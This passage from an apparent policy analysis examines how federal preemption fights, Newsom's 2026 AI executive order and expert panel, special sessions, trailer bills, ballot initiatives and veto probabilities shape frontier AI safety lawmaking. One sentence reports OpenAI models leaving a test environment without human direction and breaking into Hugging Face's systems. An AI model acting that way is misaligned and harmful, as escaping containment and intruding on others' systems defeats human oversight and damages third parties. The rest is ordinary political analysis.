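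Four or five Republicans were therefore firmly opposed, and seven is a reasonable upper limit. Even Blackburn had been willing to accept a five-year version. If four to seven Republicans opposed the moratorium and the rest would have accepted it, it had 46 to 49 supporters.

The choice of procedure mattered so much because the moratorium was only a few votes from surviving in a budget bill, but would have been 11 to 14 votes short of cloture as an ordinary bill. If Blackburn had kept to the deal, the amendment to remove the moratorium would have had 50 votes with Collins, and 51 if Johnson had also joined. Cruz told the Senate that the compromise could have "passed easily" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). That was probably too optimistic, but the compromise could have passed.

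Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* calls the 99 to 1 vote the most compelling evidence that sweeping preemption will be hard to enact. Such preemption probably will be hard to enact, but the shortage of votes for cloture is better evidence of this than the 99 to 1 vote.

### The defence bill

Supporters tried again in late 2025 with the defence bill that Congress passes every year. It was a natural choice because most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT has been part of that bill, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, led the final push.

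Unlike a reconciliation bill, the defence bill can be filibustered, so it needs 60 votes in the Senate. Supporters of preemption hoped Democrats would accept a provision they disliked in order to pass the rest of the bill. But several Republican lawmakers and governors also objected, as Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reports.

On 2 December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. He described it as a bill "you have to build a separate coalition on", according to PYMNTS. The attempt ended without a vote on preemption, so no roll call shows how close it came. Scalise's remark suggests party leaders thought preemption could lose the defence bill more votes than it would gain.

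### What the executive order could do

Later that month, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order needs no votes in Congress. It can't repeal a state law, but it can direct agencies to use the powers they already have. Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws would become ineligible for some broadband funding. In July, the Senate had refused to attach much the same condition to the same programme.

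Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, writes that the Justice Department was the only agency to meet the 11 March deadline, by setting up a litigation task force in January. By late June, Commerce still hadn't published its list. The Federal Communications Commission was waiting for that list before considering a national disclosure standard, and the Federal Trade Commission hadn't issued its promised statement on how consumer protection law applied to AI.

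The task force had one early success. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law on AI and discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Colorado's legislators then moved to replace the law with a narrower one. Because the state backed down so quickly, the case is weak evidence of how California or New York would fare if they defended a safety law in court. But it shows that a state law can be stopped without a vote in Congress.

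Jung argues that litigation can't produce general preemption, since each case concerns one law, which the challenger has to prove unconstitutional. The administration also put political pressure on Republicans in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Such pressure may work in states where the president's party governs, but Democrats govern California and New York.

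### The stand-alone bills of 2026

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pass a national AI framework that would preempt state laws, aiming for passage by the end of the year (Proskauer (2026)). Such a bill could not avoid the 60-vote rule through reconciliation, because national rules for AI developers would face the same Byrd rule problem as the House's original ban.

Blackburn released a 291-page draft bill the same day. It would override conflicting state laws, although she had defeated the moratorium nine months earlier. Her two positions may be consistent, because she had objected in 2025 that Congress was stopping states from protecting children and artists without protecting them itself, and her draft contained federal protections for both.

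The Great American AI Act, the June draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, was the most serious House proposal. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet for major federal action, but industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it. Its three-year preemption clause let states keep general laws and laws on how people use AI. Even so, Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, rejected any attempt to preempt the states. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated a Senate draft that would also have overridden state laws, but their talks stalled in September.

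No preemption bill had become law by early December, and Trahan had dropped preemption from her own bill. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections, though a federal standard may now be more likely.

The 2026 drafts offered much more in return for preemption than the moratorium had. Obernolte had said in early 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing", but the House then tried to do that in a bill that needed no Democratic votes. When supporters had to find 60 senators, they added federal duties for developers. Other things had also changed, including the evidence of danger from AI, but the higher threshold gave supporters a strong reason to offer Democrats something.

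### Whether safety advocates gain from the filibuster

The filibuster arguably protects AI safety laws because a state can pass one by simple majority, while opponents in Congress need 60 senators to preempt it. If developers follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, as Obsolete says companies typically do, one large state can in effect regulate the whole country. California did this with data privacy in 2018. Technology companies warned of a patchwork of state laws and called for a national law, but Congress hadn't passed one six years later.

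The events of 2025 support this argument only in part. The filibuster forced supporters of the moratorium to use a budget bill, where the Byrd rule made them weaken it and tie it to broadband money. The Senate then voted on it by simple majority, so a few Republican rebels, rather than the filibuster, saved the state laws. Advocates can't count on the same rebels for every bill because, as Mowshowitz points out, the campaign against the moratorium had little to do with catastrophic risks. Its Republican opponents mostly talked about children, artists and states' rights.

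A narrower bill could satisfy many of those opponents and still displace the main frontier AI safety laws. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have left states free to regulate deepfakes and other uses of AI while preempting rules on how companies develop models. The filibuster protects SB 53 and the RAISE Act from such a bill only if 41 senators care enough about these laws to block it. Democrats have enough seats to do so alone, but some may prefer to trade the state laws for a federal standard.

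The 60-vote rule helps safety advocates when existing state laws are stricter than the middle member of Congress wants, and hurts them when those laws are weaker. In the 15-member chamber from the first section, suppose state laws provide a strictness of 8.5. Under majority rule, members 1 to 8 would cut this to 8. A 60 percent rule stops them because they need a ninth vote, and member 9 prefers 8.5 to 8. At a strictness of 7.5, as in the earlier example, the same rule blocks a stricter law.

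The first situation was more likely in 2025, when most Republican senators were willing to suspend state laws without replacing them. The second is more likely from January 2027. With 56 Democratic seats, the middle senator will be a Democrat who probably wants more than SB 53 requires. Democratic leaders can also keep a preemption bill off the floor without a filibuster. So until 2029, the 60-vote rule will add little protection for state laws and will make a national law harder to pass if Trump is willing to sign one.

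That is a serious drawback, because state laws are a limited substitute for a national one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are weaker than the Cruz–Klobuchar draft would have been, and state laws can be challenged in court and depend on each state's politics, as Colorado's experience shows. Relying on them also raises a democratic objection, because California has only about 12 percent of the country's people, and everyone else may end up living under rules made by legislators they can't vote for. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who supported the moratorium, argued that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and that Congress should set the rules.

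The 60-vote rule gives safety advocates something to bargain with. Companies want uniform rules, but as long as 41 senators can block preemption, the companies can't get it from Congress without offering a federal standard in return. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" and warned that it would leave neither state action nor a national policy. But the advocates' leverage produces a national law only if companies and their allies want preemption more than they dislike the standard, and the 2026 negotiations didn't produce such a law.

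Advocates who think the states have done too little may still want to abolish the filibuster if Democrats win the presidency in 2028. But a later Republican majority could repeal any new federal law and preempt the state laws in a single bill that the Byrd rule couldn't weaken.

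## Acting with fewer votes: executive orders, must-pass bills and ballot measures

When supporters of preemption couldn't get 60 senators to back it, they turned to an executive order. Supporters of frontier AI safety laws can also look for ways around a threshold, but each still requires someone's consent. An executive order requires the fewest people to agree and is also the easiest to reverse.

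| Route | Consent still needed | Who can undo it | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The governor or president | The same official or a successor, acting alone | Newsom's order of 18 September 2026 |
| New governor | The voters, then a majority of each chamber for each bill | A later legislature and governor | Xavier Becerra, elected in November 2026 |
| Must-pass bill | The bill's negotiators, plus the usual votes and signature | A later law | The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal on chip exports |
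| California ballot measure | Enough signatures, then a majority of those voting on it | The voters, unless the measure lets the legislature amend it | A proposed California AI Safety Commission |

### Newsom's order of September 2026

An executive order can't put a new duty on a private company unless an existing law allows it, but a state has some leverage as a customer. In a March 2026 order on AI purchasing, the Governor of California (2026) gave one agency 120 days to recommend changes to the rules for suspending contractors. The order also lets state departments keep buying from a company that the federal government labels a supply chain risk if the state's information security chief finds the label improper. Orders like this affect what companies can sell to the state, but not which models they train or release.

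Newsom's order of 18 September 2026 dealt with safety directly, telling two state agencies to work with outside experts and recommend stronger AI safety laws within two months. The agencies had to consider an emergency shutoff, or "kill switch", for frontier models, which SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier, would have required. The order did not itself require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that Newsom asked for changes in state law, which only the legislature or the voters can make.

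The order also sped up two laws that Newsom had signed the week before. SB 813 lets the state certify independent organisations to check whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. According to *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026), the experts were also to consider stationing independent auditors inside frontier AI companies. Newsom could accelerate the two laws immediately because the legislature had already passed them, but he couldn't station auditors inside a company without its consent.

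When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for rules based on evidence about AI systems, and by September 2026 much more of that evidence existed. In July, OpenAI models had left a test environment without human direction and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation* (Wright, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon later resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of acting irresponsibly, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities.

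Newsom also had a political incentive to change his position. Kuang describes him as a likely presidential candidate in 2028, and President Trump had dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy". The change gave Newsom a popular way to distinguish himself from Trump, so it doesn't show how much the incidents persuaded him.

Asking for recommendations also committed him to little. The legislature had finished its work for the year, and he would leave office in January, so he was unlikely to have to sign or veto a bill based on them. SB 813 and AB 1405, which he signed, are stronger evidence of what he would accept. Still, he had begun asking for more than SB 53 within a year of signing it. A governor who signs a modest first law may therefore want more before his term ends, at least when events make the danger more obvious.

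### The November report and the parts that need a statute

Newsom named four advisers on 23 September: the technology executive Jason Goldman and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). Their 85-page report came out on 18 November. A CalMatters article that Lost Coast Outpost (2026) republished, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, lists its main recommendations.

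The panel wanted developers of large AI systems to show that they can shut their models down. SB 1047 had a similar requirement, but the panel would also let state officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The panel also recommended mandatory testing by independent auditors, state safety and security standards, and government limits on using AI to design AI. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

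Several recommendations would restore provisions Wiener gave up to get SB 53 signed, including the shutdown requirement, independent audits and whistleblower protections for contractors. The panel would also extend those protections to former employees and cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours.

Nearly all of this needs a statute. The 15-day deadline is in SB 53, so an agency can't shorten it, and no governor can create the proposed shutdown power by executive order. The agencies can do more about auditors, since SB 813 and AB 1405 already give them a role. But the panel wanted the state to license auditors and to consider assigning them to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with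 the labs. Preventing companies from choosing their own auditors would probably need new legislation.

The panel suggested funding CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. The surcharge might need a two-thirds vote in each chamber, because California's constitution sets that threshold for raising state taxes and defines a tax to include many charges that pay for something other than regulating the payer. Sponsors could avoid that risk by funding the cluster from the ordinary budget.

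On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue another order the following week. It would let agencies "fast-track their administrative work" on AI laws that he thought could pass within months, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). He had not issued it by 5 December. Such an order could save time if agencies planned their hiring and drafted rules early, but it can't require developers to comply with a bill that hasn't passed.

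Newsom's orders will stay in force after he leaves office on 4 January 2027, unless his successor cancels them. A successor can do so quickly, as Trump did when he revoked Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Biden's order shows that an executive order can impose real duties when an old statute is broad enough. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold that SB 1047 later used.

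### A new governor and the bills for 2027

A bill that lacks the votes to override a veto can still become law if voters elect a new governor who will sign it, because it then needs only a majority of each chamber.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, called Newsom's report "a starting point that I will build on". He promised early legislation on safety standards, outside verification and incident reporting, as well as "real shutdown authority". Sponsors know more about his position than they knew about Newsom's when they passed SB 1047. But Becerra hasn't promised to sign any specific bill, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 even though he agreed that developers should have the safety protocols it required. "Real shutdown authority" could also mean either that state officials can order a shutdown on their own judgment or that they must go to court first.

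Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. He didn't name them, but Lost Coast Outpost identifies two senators with relevant proposals. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, wants safety standards and mandatory evaluations, which are close to Becerra's stated aims. Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, which will be a harder test of the new governor because his stated aims don't include limiting how fast companies develop AI. Sponsors who want both could keep them in separate bills, so that a veto of the pacing bill wouldn't also stop the safety standards.

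The companies' position may matter as much as it did for SB 53. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged by the report's treatment of independent evaluation. Cuéllar had helped lead the working group that Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047. A company commits to less by praising a report than by supporting a bill, particularly one that lets officials shut down its products.

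### Special sessions and urgency laws

Newsom said he would ideally like the legislature to pass the new bills in a special session. Under Article IV, section 8 of the California constitution, a law passed in a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends. To take effect immediately, a bill normally has to be an urgency law, which needs the votes of two-thirds of each chamber. Lost Coast Outpost incorrectly reports that passing the bills in a special session would let them take effect immediately.

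| Type of bill | Assembly | Senate | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill passed in the 2027 regular session | 41 | 21 | 1 January 2028 |
| Ordinary bill passed in a special session | 41 | 21 | 91st day after the session ends |
| Urgency law, in either kind of session | 54 | 27 | As soon as it is enacted |
| Budget-related bill | 41 | 21 | On signature, or on a date the bill sets |

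*All four also need the governor's consent, unless the legislature overrides a veto.*

A special session can still save months. If one ended on 31 January 2027, its laws would take effect on 2 May, eight months before those of the regular session. The 2023 law on petrol prices, which Jasmeet Bains opposed, passed in a special session. Newsom signed it on 28 March and it took effect on 26 June. A special session also avoids a waiting period. In a regular session, neither chamber can act on most bills until the 31st day after their introduction, unless three-quarters of its members waive the rule.

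Only the governor can call a special session, and the legislature may then pass laws only on the subjects named in the proclamation. This gives the governor some control over the agenda, in addition to the veto. Becerra could call a session on audits and incident reporting and leave out the pace of AI development, but he can't make members pass anything.

Recommendations from Newsom's agencies were due on 16 November, when the old legislature still had two weeks left, but he didn't call it back. After the new legislature is sworn in on 7 December, he could call a session himself during the next four weeks, though he thought Becerra was more likely to make that decision.

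An urgency law needs as many votes as an override, so SB 53 had enough support to qualify and SB 1047 did not. The extra votes are easier to get for an urgency law because members aren't defying the governor, who may be asking for their help. Sponsors must include a statement of why the law is urgent, and each chamber votes on that statement separately from the rest of the bill.

The constitution also bars urgency laws from creating an office or changing an office's duties, which could be a problem for a bill that sets up a new AI regulator. Sponsors could use an urgency bill for the reporting deadline and the duty to show that a model can be shut down, and create the regulator in an ordinary bill. If the urgency bill failed to reach 54 votes, they could remove the urgency clause and pass it by majority.

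### Attaching a provision to a bill that must pass

Budget-related bills are the exception to the two-thirds rule for immediate effect. Since 2010, California's constitution has let the legislature pass the budget bill by simple majority, along with other bills that contain appropriations and are identified in the budget bill as related to it. Legislators often use these related bills, known as trailer bills, to change policy as well as spending. They could pass AI safety rules in a trailer bill by including a small appropriation for enforcement.

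A budget trailer bill needs 13 fewer Assembly votes than an urgency law, but it is slower than an urgency law passed in January because the budget is due in June. The governor negotiates the budget with the leaders of the two chambers, and any of the three can try to keep an AI provision out. Critics object that trailer bills often get little scrutiny from policy committees. That is a real drawback for technical rules on AI developers, because legislators are most likely to catch drafting errors in committee.

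In Congress, the annual defence bill serves a similar purpose. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so a provision attached to it gets floor time that a separate bill might never get. Attaching a provision can also win it votes, as supporters of preemption hoped in 2025. The president must sign or veto the whole package. If he values the defence bill at 10 and puts the AI provision's harm at 4, he signs the package, although he would have vetoed the provision by itself.

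The threat of an override is also more credible for a defence bill, and Congress overrode Trump's veto of one in his first term. But a president who dislikes a provision enough may still be willing to veto the bill, and members will then blame the provision's sponsors for putting the whole bill at risk.

Attaching an AI safety provision to a must-pass bill doesn't remove the 60-vote requirement, and it adds people who can stop the provision. The House and Senate usually pass different versions of the defence bill, and the leaders of their armed services committees settle the final text with party leaders. They can drop a provision that one chamber has approved, without a separate vote on it. Members can then usually only accept or reject the final text.

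The GAIN AI Act, a proposal on exports of advanced AI chips, failed at this stage in 2025. It would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries. The Senate included it in its version of the defence bill, which passed in October by 77 to 20. Support for the Act itself was weaker than that count suggests, because senators were voting on the whole bill. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lobbied against the Act, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, opposed it. In December the negotiators left it out of the final bill, so no senator had to vote against it in public.

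The final bill did require the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including systems that might match human abilities. That provision was easier to keep because it concerned the military's own planning and didn't block any company's sales. A duty on AI developers resembles the chip proposal more than the Pentagon committee, so sponsors can expect similar resistance. They need support from the few members who write the final text, and it helps if both chambers have already passed the same wording.

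### Ballot measures

California's voters can pass a law by ballot initiative without the legislature or the governor, whose veto covers only bills that the legislature passes. Supporters must first collect signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, or 8 percent for a constitutional amendment. Those thresholds are 546,651 and 874,641 signatures based on 2022 turnout, and turnout in November 2026 will set new ones. The measure then passes if a majority of those voting on it approve.

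A proposed initiative to create a California AI Safety Commission, which the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed in January 2026, shows how strict a ballot measure can be. The commission's seven appointed members would certify frontier AI companies each year and could issue emergency orders to prevent imminent catastrophe. In limited circumstances, they could also delay an increase in an AI system's capabilities. Fines could reach 20 percent of a company's revenue from California, whereas the maximum penalty in SB 53 is $1 million. Some wilful violations would be felonies, with two to six years in prison.

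The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that the commission would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, with the companies covering most of it. The office reviews every proposed initiative before supporters collect signatures, so its analysis doesn't show that the measure had much backing. Filing a measure costs $2,000, while paying people to gather enough signatures usually costs millions.

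Initiatives can be stricter than bills because their sponsors need to satisfy only the middle voter. Like a governor who can accept or reject a bill but not amend it, that voter can choose only between the initiative and current law. If current law has a strictness of 3 and the middle voter's ideal is 6, that voter will accept anything up to 9. In practice the limit is probably lower, since opponents can spend heavily on advertising and voters unsure of a complicated measure may vote no.

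Companies can also use ballot measures. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, which exempted their drivers from a new employment law, and won with nearly 59 percent of the vote. An AI company could propose a milder rival to a safety measure. If voters pass two measures that conflict, the one with more yes votes prevails. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, filed competing measures on protecting children from chatbots in late 2025, then combined them in January 2026. Similar bargaining could happen over a frontier AI measure aimed at catastrophic risk.

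Opponents can also challenge a law after it passes, by forcing a referendum. They have 90 days from enactment to collect signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor. If they succeed, the law is suspended until voters decide. Tobacco companies used a referendum to delay California's ban on most flavoured tobacco. Newsom signed the ban in August 2020, but it took effect only in December 2022, after voters upheld it. If AI companies did the same to a safety law passed in 2027, it might not take effect until after the November 2028 election. Urgency laws are exempt from referendums, which gives sponsors another reason to seek 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate.

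The legislature can bypass the governor by proposing a constitutional amendment, which goes directly to the voters if two-thirds of each chamber approve it. This takes as many votes as overriding a veto, but it doesn't require a vetoed bill or members willing to break the custom against overrides. An amendment would be poorly suited to detailed rules on AI models, though it could create a regulator with the power to write them.

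### Speed and durability

Newsom could sign an executive order in a day, while the next regular chance for a ballot initiative is November 2028. The initiative would be much harder to reverse. California's legislature can't amend or repeal a law that voters passed by initiative without their approval, unless the law allows it. Proposition 22, for example, permits amendments only by seven-eighths of each chamber. A governor who disliked an AI safety initiative couldn't cancel it, but could appoint unsympathetic officials if the measure gave the governor that power.

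Durability is less valuable if a law may need frequent changes. A computing threshold that identifies the most dangerous models today could miss them in three years, as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing. If an initiative fixed that threshold, it would be hard to correct. Drafters can reduce this risk by letting a regulator update the definitions, or by letting the legislature amend the law only in ways that further its purpose. Proposition 24, the privacy initiative that California passed in 2020, uses the second method and requires only a majority vote in each chamber.

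A ballot measure can also influence legislators before anyone votes on it. In 2018, Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had collected enough signatures for a privacy initiative and offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed a privacy law first. The legislature passed one unanimously, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it on the last day for withdrawing the initiative. Companies that disliked the bill still preferred it to the initiative, because the legislature could later amend the bill but not the initiative. Supporters of AI safety could make the same offer before the 2028 election, but they would need polling that convinced companies the measure would pass, and money for a credible signature campaign.

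## Choosing between the executive's consent and a larger majority

Sponsors can make only so many concessions before a bill stops being worth passing. They can use those concessions to win the consent of the governor or president, or to add legislators to the majority they already have. The better choice is whichever raises the chance of a useful law more.

### A formula for the decision

A bill becomes law if it passes and the executive then signs it, or if it passes and the legislature overrides a veto. So

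P(law) = P(passage) × [P(signature) + P(veto) × P(override)]

P(override) is the chance of an override given a veto. A bill that becomes law without a signature counts as signed, so P(veto) is 1 − P(signature). In Congress, P(passage) includes the chance of getting 60 votes for cloture.

For a California bill, the long-run average veto rate is a reasonable first guess at the probability of a veto. Micheli (2025), in *How Many Bills Historically Get to the Governor's Desk?*, puts it at 17.4 percent over 42 years, with a low of just over 1 percent under Jerry Brown and a high of 35 percent under Arnold Schwarzenegger. Newsom's own rate rose from about 8 percent in 2021 to 16 percent in 2024, so even a governor's record is only a rough guide. Sponsors also can't assume that a governor of their own party will sign. MultiState found that six of the ten states with the highest veto rates in 2025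 and 2026 were under one-party control, with Colorado and California at the top. But its rates are shares of all bills introduced, so they also reflect how many bills each legislature passes.

The next table uses invented numbers. Strictness is 0 with no law, 8 under the strong bill, and 6 under the weaker bill. A governor whose ideal strictness is 3 would accept at most 6.

| Bill | Passage | Signature | Override after a veto | Becomes law | Strictness × chance |
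|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong bill the governor dislikes | 90% | 15% | 1% | 14% | 1.1 |
| Weaker bill the governor accepts | 95% | 90% | 1% | 86% | 5.1 |
| Strong bill with two-thirds support, where custom rules out overrides | 99% | 15% | 1% | 16% | 1.3 |
| Strong bill with two-thirds support, where overrides are common | 99% | 15% | 50% | 57% | 4.6 |

*All the percentages are invented for illustration.*

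The first bill's chance of becoming law is 0.9 × (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.01), or about 14 percent. Gaining a two-thirds majority raises this only to 16 percent if the legislature never uses it to override a veto, and nearly all of the gain comes from more certain passage. An override chance of 1 percent is high for California, where the legislature has overridden none of about 9,500 vetoes since 1980. Even at Congress's historical override rate of 7.3 percent, the third bill would have only a 21 percent chance of becoming law.

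The weaker bill does best in this example, but that depends on the inputs. The strong bill would be the better choice if the governor had at least a 71 percent chance of signing it. With two-thirds support and an unfriendly governor, it would need about a 59 percent chance of an override. Some states may reach that. In Kansas, the Republican legislature overrode about two-thirds of the vetoes that Laura Kelly, a Democrat, issued in 2025 and 2026, according to MultiState. In Kentucky, where an override takes only a simple majority, Republicans overrode nearly all the vetoes of Andy Beshear, also a Democrat.

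Multiplying strictness by probability also assumes that a law three-quarters as strict does three-quarters as much good. Someone who thinks that only a ban on releasing unsafe models would prevent a catastrophe will reject that assumption, and may value a law without the ban at close to nothing. With the numbers above, the weaker bill is the better choice if it is worth at least a sixth as much as the strong one. Most disagreements about whether to compromise are probably about this ratio, which can't be estimated from vote counts.

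### What an extra vote is worth

Votes help in steps. California has six different vote requirements, from a simple majority up to four-fifths, as Micheli (2025) explains in *Bills by Vote Requirement in California*, but the higher ones apply to special kinds of bill. An ordinary bill passes the Assembly with 41 votes, and votes 42 to 53 meet no further legal threshold. The 54th makes an override possible, so it matters only if the members might actually attempt one. (It would also let sponsors add an urgency clause, but that requires the governor's consent too.)

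The first few surplus votes are still useful as insurance against absences. Suppose each supporter has a 3 percent chance of missing the vote, independently of the others. A bill with exactly 41 supporters then passes only 29 percent of the time. With 43 supporters the chance is 86 percent, and with 45 it is 99 percent. After that, more votes add almost nothing until the total approaches the 54 needed for an override, when absences could again decide the result. A sponsor planning an override would want about 58 firm supporters.

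If winning surplus votes requires concessions, it can make a bill worse without making it more likely to become law. Suppose a sponsor with 48 votes has to give up 0.2 points on the strictness scale for each of the next six. The bill falls from 8 to 6.8, and the governor still won't sign it. The sponsor has made more than half of the concessions the governor wanted and gained only a theoretical override. Lowering the bill's strictness by another 0.8 points would have secured the governor's signature.

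### Whether a large margin persuades a governor

Supporters of a bill often reply that a big majority puts pressure on a governor to sign. In 2024, 90 percent of the bills Newsom vetoed had two-thirds support in both chambers, but this is weak evidence against the claim without the matching figure for the bills he signed. If that figure was 99 percent, bills with such support were more likely to be signed than other bills, and if it was 80 percent, they were less likely.

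Nobody appears to have published the share of signed bills that had two-thirds support in both chambers, but it can be treated as a variable because the other totals are available. Newsom signed 1,017 bills in 2024 and vetoed 189. Of the vetoed bills, 170 had two-thirds support in both chambers and 19 did not.

| Assumed share of signed bills with two-thirds in both chambers | Veto rate for bills with two-thirds | Veto rate for other bills |
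|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 9% |
| 90% | 16% | 16% |
| 95% | 15% | 27% |

Bills with two-thirds support were not much less likely to be vetoed than the average bill. Even if every signed bill had reached two-thirds, Newsom would have vetoed 170 of 1,187 such bills, or 14 percent, compared with 16 percent of all bills. For 2021, the Los Angeles Times counted 56 such bills among his 66 vetoes, and the same calculation gives a veto rate of at least 6.8 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for all bills.

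The true share for 2024 was probably around 90 percent or higher, because nearly every bill that reaches a vote passes easily. In *Measuring Legislative Behavior*, Latner, Dekhtyar and colleagues plotted more than 5,000 California measures that had floor votes in 2015 and 2016, and most passed unanimously or nearly so. Many of these were ceremonial resolutions, so the result overstates agreement on real laws. But the next largest group was bills that nearly all Democrats supported and nearly all Republicans opposed. In 2024, a party-line bill would also have cleared two-thirds, with about 59 votes in the Assembly and 29 in the Senate, assuming Democrats missed votes at their usual rate.

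A governor therefore learns very little from a large margin, because almost every bill has one. LAist's *The 2024 California bills Gavin Newsom signed into law* (2024) includes a bill on menstrual products in prisons that passed without a no vote. KQED describes a bill on training police in interviewing that Newsom vetoed even though it also passed without a no vote.

Falling short of two-thirds may be more informative. If 95 percent of signed bills cleared that mark, the bills that missed it had a veto rate of 27 percent, nearly twice that of the others. SB 1047 missed it because a quarter of Assembly Democrats withheld their votes. But the same organised opposition can cause both a low vote count and a veto, and if it did here, six more votes wouldn't have removed the cause of the veto. Large margins and signatures can also share a cause. SB 53 had a larger majority partly because its sponsors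 had already made it acceptable to the governor.

The best direct research is on presidents. Fowler and Marshall (2017) studied over 3,400 bills in Congress from 1981 to 2008. They called a bill veto-proof if it received at least 66 percent of a recorded vote in one chamber and either the same share or unanimous consent in the other. These majorities made no significant difference to the probability of a veto. Fowler and Marshall attribute this to presidents using pocket vetoes at the end of a session, when Congress could no longer override them.

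This suggests that a majority deters a veto only if the legislature can still use it to override. California's governor has no pocket veto, but the legislature's custom of not overriding vetoes has much the same effect all year. A bill with two-thirds support should therefore deter a veto more in Congress than in Sacramento, provided it reaches the president early enough for an override vote. Fowler and Marshall also found that presidents were more likely to attach a signing statement to a veto-proof bill. A president who gives in to a large majority can thus sign the bill and record objections, which may be a warning about how the administration will enforce the law.

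In the same study, a threat made before the bill passed raised the chance of a veto more than any other factor it examined. Sponsors therefore learn more from what the executive says about a bill than from its vote margin, even though some threats are bluffs.

Winning more votes also doesn't resolve a governor's specific objection to a bill. In 2021, the legislature passed AB 70 with support from both parties. The bill would have required the state to verify companies that make synthetic genes. According to the Los Angeles Times, Newsom vetoed it partly because its estimated cost of $4.2 million a year was not in the state budget. To meet that objection, the sponsors needed to find the money, which even a unanimous vote wouldn't have provided.

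### The case for building around the executive

A narrow coalition consists of a bare majority in each chamber with a small cushion, the executive, and whichever companies or experts the executive listens to. Its main advantage is that concessions go to the person who can stop the bill. CalMatters gives an example from 2025. Ash Kalra, a San Jose Democrat, had wanted for years to protect workers from abusive foreign labour contractors, but Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier version of his bill. Newsom signed the new one after Kalra met his concerns by narrowing it to farmworkers. The same year, Newsom vetoed a bill to let community colleges offer nursing degrees. Nurses' unions, hospitals and the colleges all supported it, but he found it "nearly identical" to one he had already rejected.

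Kalra succeeded, but by his account it took seven years, and the final law did nothing for workers outside farming. That may be acceptable for a labour bill, but seven years is a long time to wait for rules on AI.

A small group can also change its demands quickly. Anton Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement formed around a pause at GPT-4's level, or around a training threshold of 10^25 operations, would be unworkable by now because models have passed both. Leicht thinks a narrow elite movement can revise such details, while a mass movement has to organise around simple ideas. The history of SB 53 partly supports this. Wiener cut audits and penalties in the last weeks before passage, which would have been harder if thousands of activists had campaigned for those provisions by name.

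But when a coalition is built around the governor's consent, the governor can ask for more once it is clear that the sponsors have no alternative. Their understanding also ends when the governor leaves office, whereas a public constituency can put pressure on the successor too.

### The case for a broad, bipartisan coalition

Most bills in Congress can't pass with a narrow coalition, because even one that Trump wants to sign will need some Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Sponsors must therefore work with the other party, though they can choose how many votes beyond 60 to seek.

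Fowler and Marshall found that congressional leaders often built very large majorities on purpose. The estimated chance of a veto-proof vote was 5 percentage points higher when leaders had combined several bills into one, almost 20 points higher when someone had filed for cloture, and 26 points higher when a conference of both chambers had settled the text. Leaders may use these procedures mostly on important bills that already have wide support, so the figures probably overstate the procedures' own effect. Still, combining bills gives each faction something to vote for, which could help an AI bill whose possible supporters want different things.

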